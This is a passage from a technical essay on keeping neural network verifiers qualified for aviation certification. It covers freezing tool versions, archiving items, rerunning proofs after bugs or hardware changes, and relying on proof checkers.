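NeuralSAT's team says the tool needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, and the 2025 and 2026 reports list the same code identifier for it. If the code was the same, NeuralSAT's drop from second place among seven tools to fourth among thirteen suggests how far a frozen tool can fall behind. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks also changed. The organisers may also have copied an old identifier, as they probably did for Marabou in 2024.

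### A ten-year programme

Suppose the runway project freezes its version of α,β-CROWN in year two and the aircraft enters service in year three. The project claims credit only for the robustness check, so the verifier needs TQL-5.

| Year | Event | Work on the tool | Work on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The project freezes the verifier | Complete the TQL-5 package | Run all 1,000 problems |
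| 4 | Somebody finds a soundness bug that affects the network | Repair or replace the verifier, analyse the change, repeat the tests and add a new one | Rerun all 1,000 problems |
| 6 | Nvidia drops support for the GPU, and the company replaces it | Analyse the change and repeat the tests on the new machine | None, unless the tests reveal an old error |
| 7 | Engineers retrain the network | None, if the requirements still cover the network | Run all 1,000 problems on the new network |

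In year four, the engineers must first determine whether their version contains the bug and whether the runway network can trigger it. If the bug concerns a layer that the network doesn't have, they can record why the bug doesn't apply, forbid that layer in the operational requirements and keep all 820 proofs.

If the bug does affect the network, every proof is in doubt, including those that supported the aircraft's approval. The engineers can copy the fix into the frozen version or upgrade to the latest one. Copying may change only a few lines, whereas an upgrade brings two years of unrelated changes that the impact analysis must cover. Rerunning all 1,000 problems, with a limit of 100 seconds each, takes at most 28 hours on one GPU, so the analysis will probably cost more than the computing.

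Suppose the repaired verifier returns 790 "verified" verdicts, 35 "violated" and 175 inconclusive. If the five new counterexamples are real, they are faults in a network that is already flying, and the company must assess the risk and involve the authority. The property is now proved in only 79% of the regions. If the project's plan required 80%, the engineers would also have to prove the property in at least ten more regions or agree on other evidence.

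In year six, the accepted proofs remain valid because the qualified set-up produced them. The old machine still works, but it may break, or the company may ban drivers that no longer receive security updates. The project could disconnect the machine from the network and buy spare GPUs before they become scarce.

Replacing the GPU can force changes to the software that runs on it. Nvidia released the RTX 5090 in January 2025, but PyTorch's standard builds didn't support it until version 2.7, in April. A verifier frozen with an older PyTorch would have needed a newer one to use that GPU, and might then have needed changes to its own code, turning a change of environment into a change of tool. The applicant should agree with the authority beforehand whether PyTorch counts as part of the tool or its environment.

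If engineers retrain the network in year seven, the verifier's qualification still holds as long as the new network has the same kinds of layer and stays within the size limits. But none of the old proofs applies to the new weights, and the engineers must also recalculate the safety margin for rounding, which depends on those weights. A new type of layer would need new operational requirements and tests. If the current exporter writes an operator set that the verifier can't read, the engineers can request an older set or keep the old exporter, and then compare the outputs again.

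### What to archive

Pothon notes that even at TQL-5 the applicant must identify and archive the items under configuration control. To be able to rerun the verifier years later, the runway project should keep:

| Item | What engineers might overlook |
|---|---|
| Source code | auto_LiRPA has its own repository, so the archive needs its exact commit as well as the verifier's |
| Container | It should hold the installed packages, because a download server may delete old versions |
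| Driver and operating system | A container uses the driver of the machine it runs on |
| Hardware | The record should give the GPU's model and memory, and the company may need a spare |
| Random seeds | The initial attack may use one as well as the search |
| Settings | Each problem may have its own time limit, batch size and splitting method |
| Licences | An old version of Gurobi or MATLAB may need a licence that the vendor no longer issues |
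| Inputs and results | The files should include the network, properties, tests, logs, final bounds and any certificates |

Tumlin and colleagues follow some of this practice for NNV3. They archived a fixed copy of the code separately from the live repository and named the container, processor and GPU in their paper. The VNN-COMP organisers check counterexamples with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python. In 2026 they published their evaluation platform so that anyone can run it locally in a container.

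PyRAT is closed source, so a company using it would need a contract with CEA for access to old versions and repairs. With any tool, the engineers should rebuild it from the archive on a clean machine soon after the freeze, while someone still remembers how to replace any missing files.

### The same tension in ESBMC

ESBMC, which verifies ordinary software, has a longer history than most neural network verifiers. Its developers entered version 1.17 in a competition in 2012, re-engineered almost every component for version 5.0 in 2018, and had reached version 7.7 by 2025. The survey *ESBMC* recommends qualifying a stable configuration with no new features, while research continues on a separate, unqualified branch. According to the survey, AbsInt does this with Astrée, and AdaCore does it with its GNAT Pro compiler.

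According to the survey, the main risk is that the branches drift apart. Researchers would then improve code that industrial users don't run, and users' repairs might never reach the research version. PhD students and postdocs do much of the development and leave when their funding ends, taking undocumented knowledge with them. The survey suggests that a company such as VeriBee, a spin-off from the project, could maintain the qualified branch for decades. ESBMC's lead developer co-wrote the survey and co-founded VeriBee, so he has a commercial interest in this solution.

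Neural network verifiers show signs of the same problem. Between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, the nnenum verifier got new student developers and moved to a new repository. The group behind NNV, a MATLAB tool, now also develops a Python successor called n2v. A company that freezes a version of either verifier can't count on the developers to repair it in ten years, and should budget for doing the repairs itself.

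### What service history can add

Pothon says that service history is still very difficult to use as evidence for airborne software, but may be more useful for tools, for instance to move a tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4. ISO 26262's method of increased confidence from use also relies on past use. It requires records of the tool's use and malfunctions, and its result applies only to the version considered. Freezing the tool version therefore lets a record build up, but each new release needs an argument that the old record is still relevant.

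Years of use are weak evidence that a tool is reliable if nobody would have noticed a false "verified" verdict. The runway project could build a better record by producing proof certificates for a random sample of its verdicts, if a checker can handle the network. If it checked 300 a year for four years and all 1,200 passed, it could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.25% of verdicts on similar problems are false. This bound wouldn't apply to a network with a new type of layer, and any certificate the checker couldn't finish checking would have to count as unresolved.

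Other users of a frozen version also gradually move to newer releases and report the bugs they find there, so the project has to work out whether each bug was already present in its own version.

### Freezing, updating or relying on a checker

Freezing the tool version suits DO-330 well because the evidence stays valid until something forces a change, but that change may be large and come at a bad time. Qualifying every release spreads out the work and brings in fixes sooner, but each release can also introduce new bugs.

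Suppose the repair in year four takes 10 working days and the move to a new GPU in year six takes 50. A project that instead qualified two releases a year for eight years would make 16 updates, which would have to average less than 3.75 days each to take less time overall. Automated tests help, but somebody still has to review the changes and known problems in the verifier, PyTorch and CUDA. A sensible compromise is to run the qualification tests on new releases once or twice a year without adopting them. The project would then have a tested candidate when it needed to replace the frozen version.

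A stable proof checker handles most of the events in the ten-year example better. A verifier bug in year four would not affect certificates already accepted, losing the GPU in year six would affect only new searches, and the engineers could use a newer verifier for the retrained network in year seven. *ESBMC* argues that a correctness certificate is meaningful only if the tool can regenerate it on demand. This is reasonable when the only record is a verdict, but not when the project has saved a proof certificate.

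The checker also has versions, and new kinds of layer may require new proof rules. LeanDojo's *TorchLean Updates* (2026) announces a framework with certificate checkers in the theorem prover Lean 4, so a project using one would have to archive the right version of Lean too. If someone found a bug in a checker, every proof that relied on it would be in doubt, but a repaired checker could recheck the saved certificates without repeating the searches that produced them.

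For a small network such as ACAS Xu, a stable checker is the best choice for a long programme, provided that verifiers keep producing output in its format. Existing checkers have not handled a network as large as the runway network, so its engineers would have to freeze one version of a verifier for now and regularly test possible replacements.
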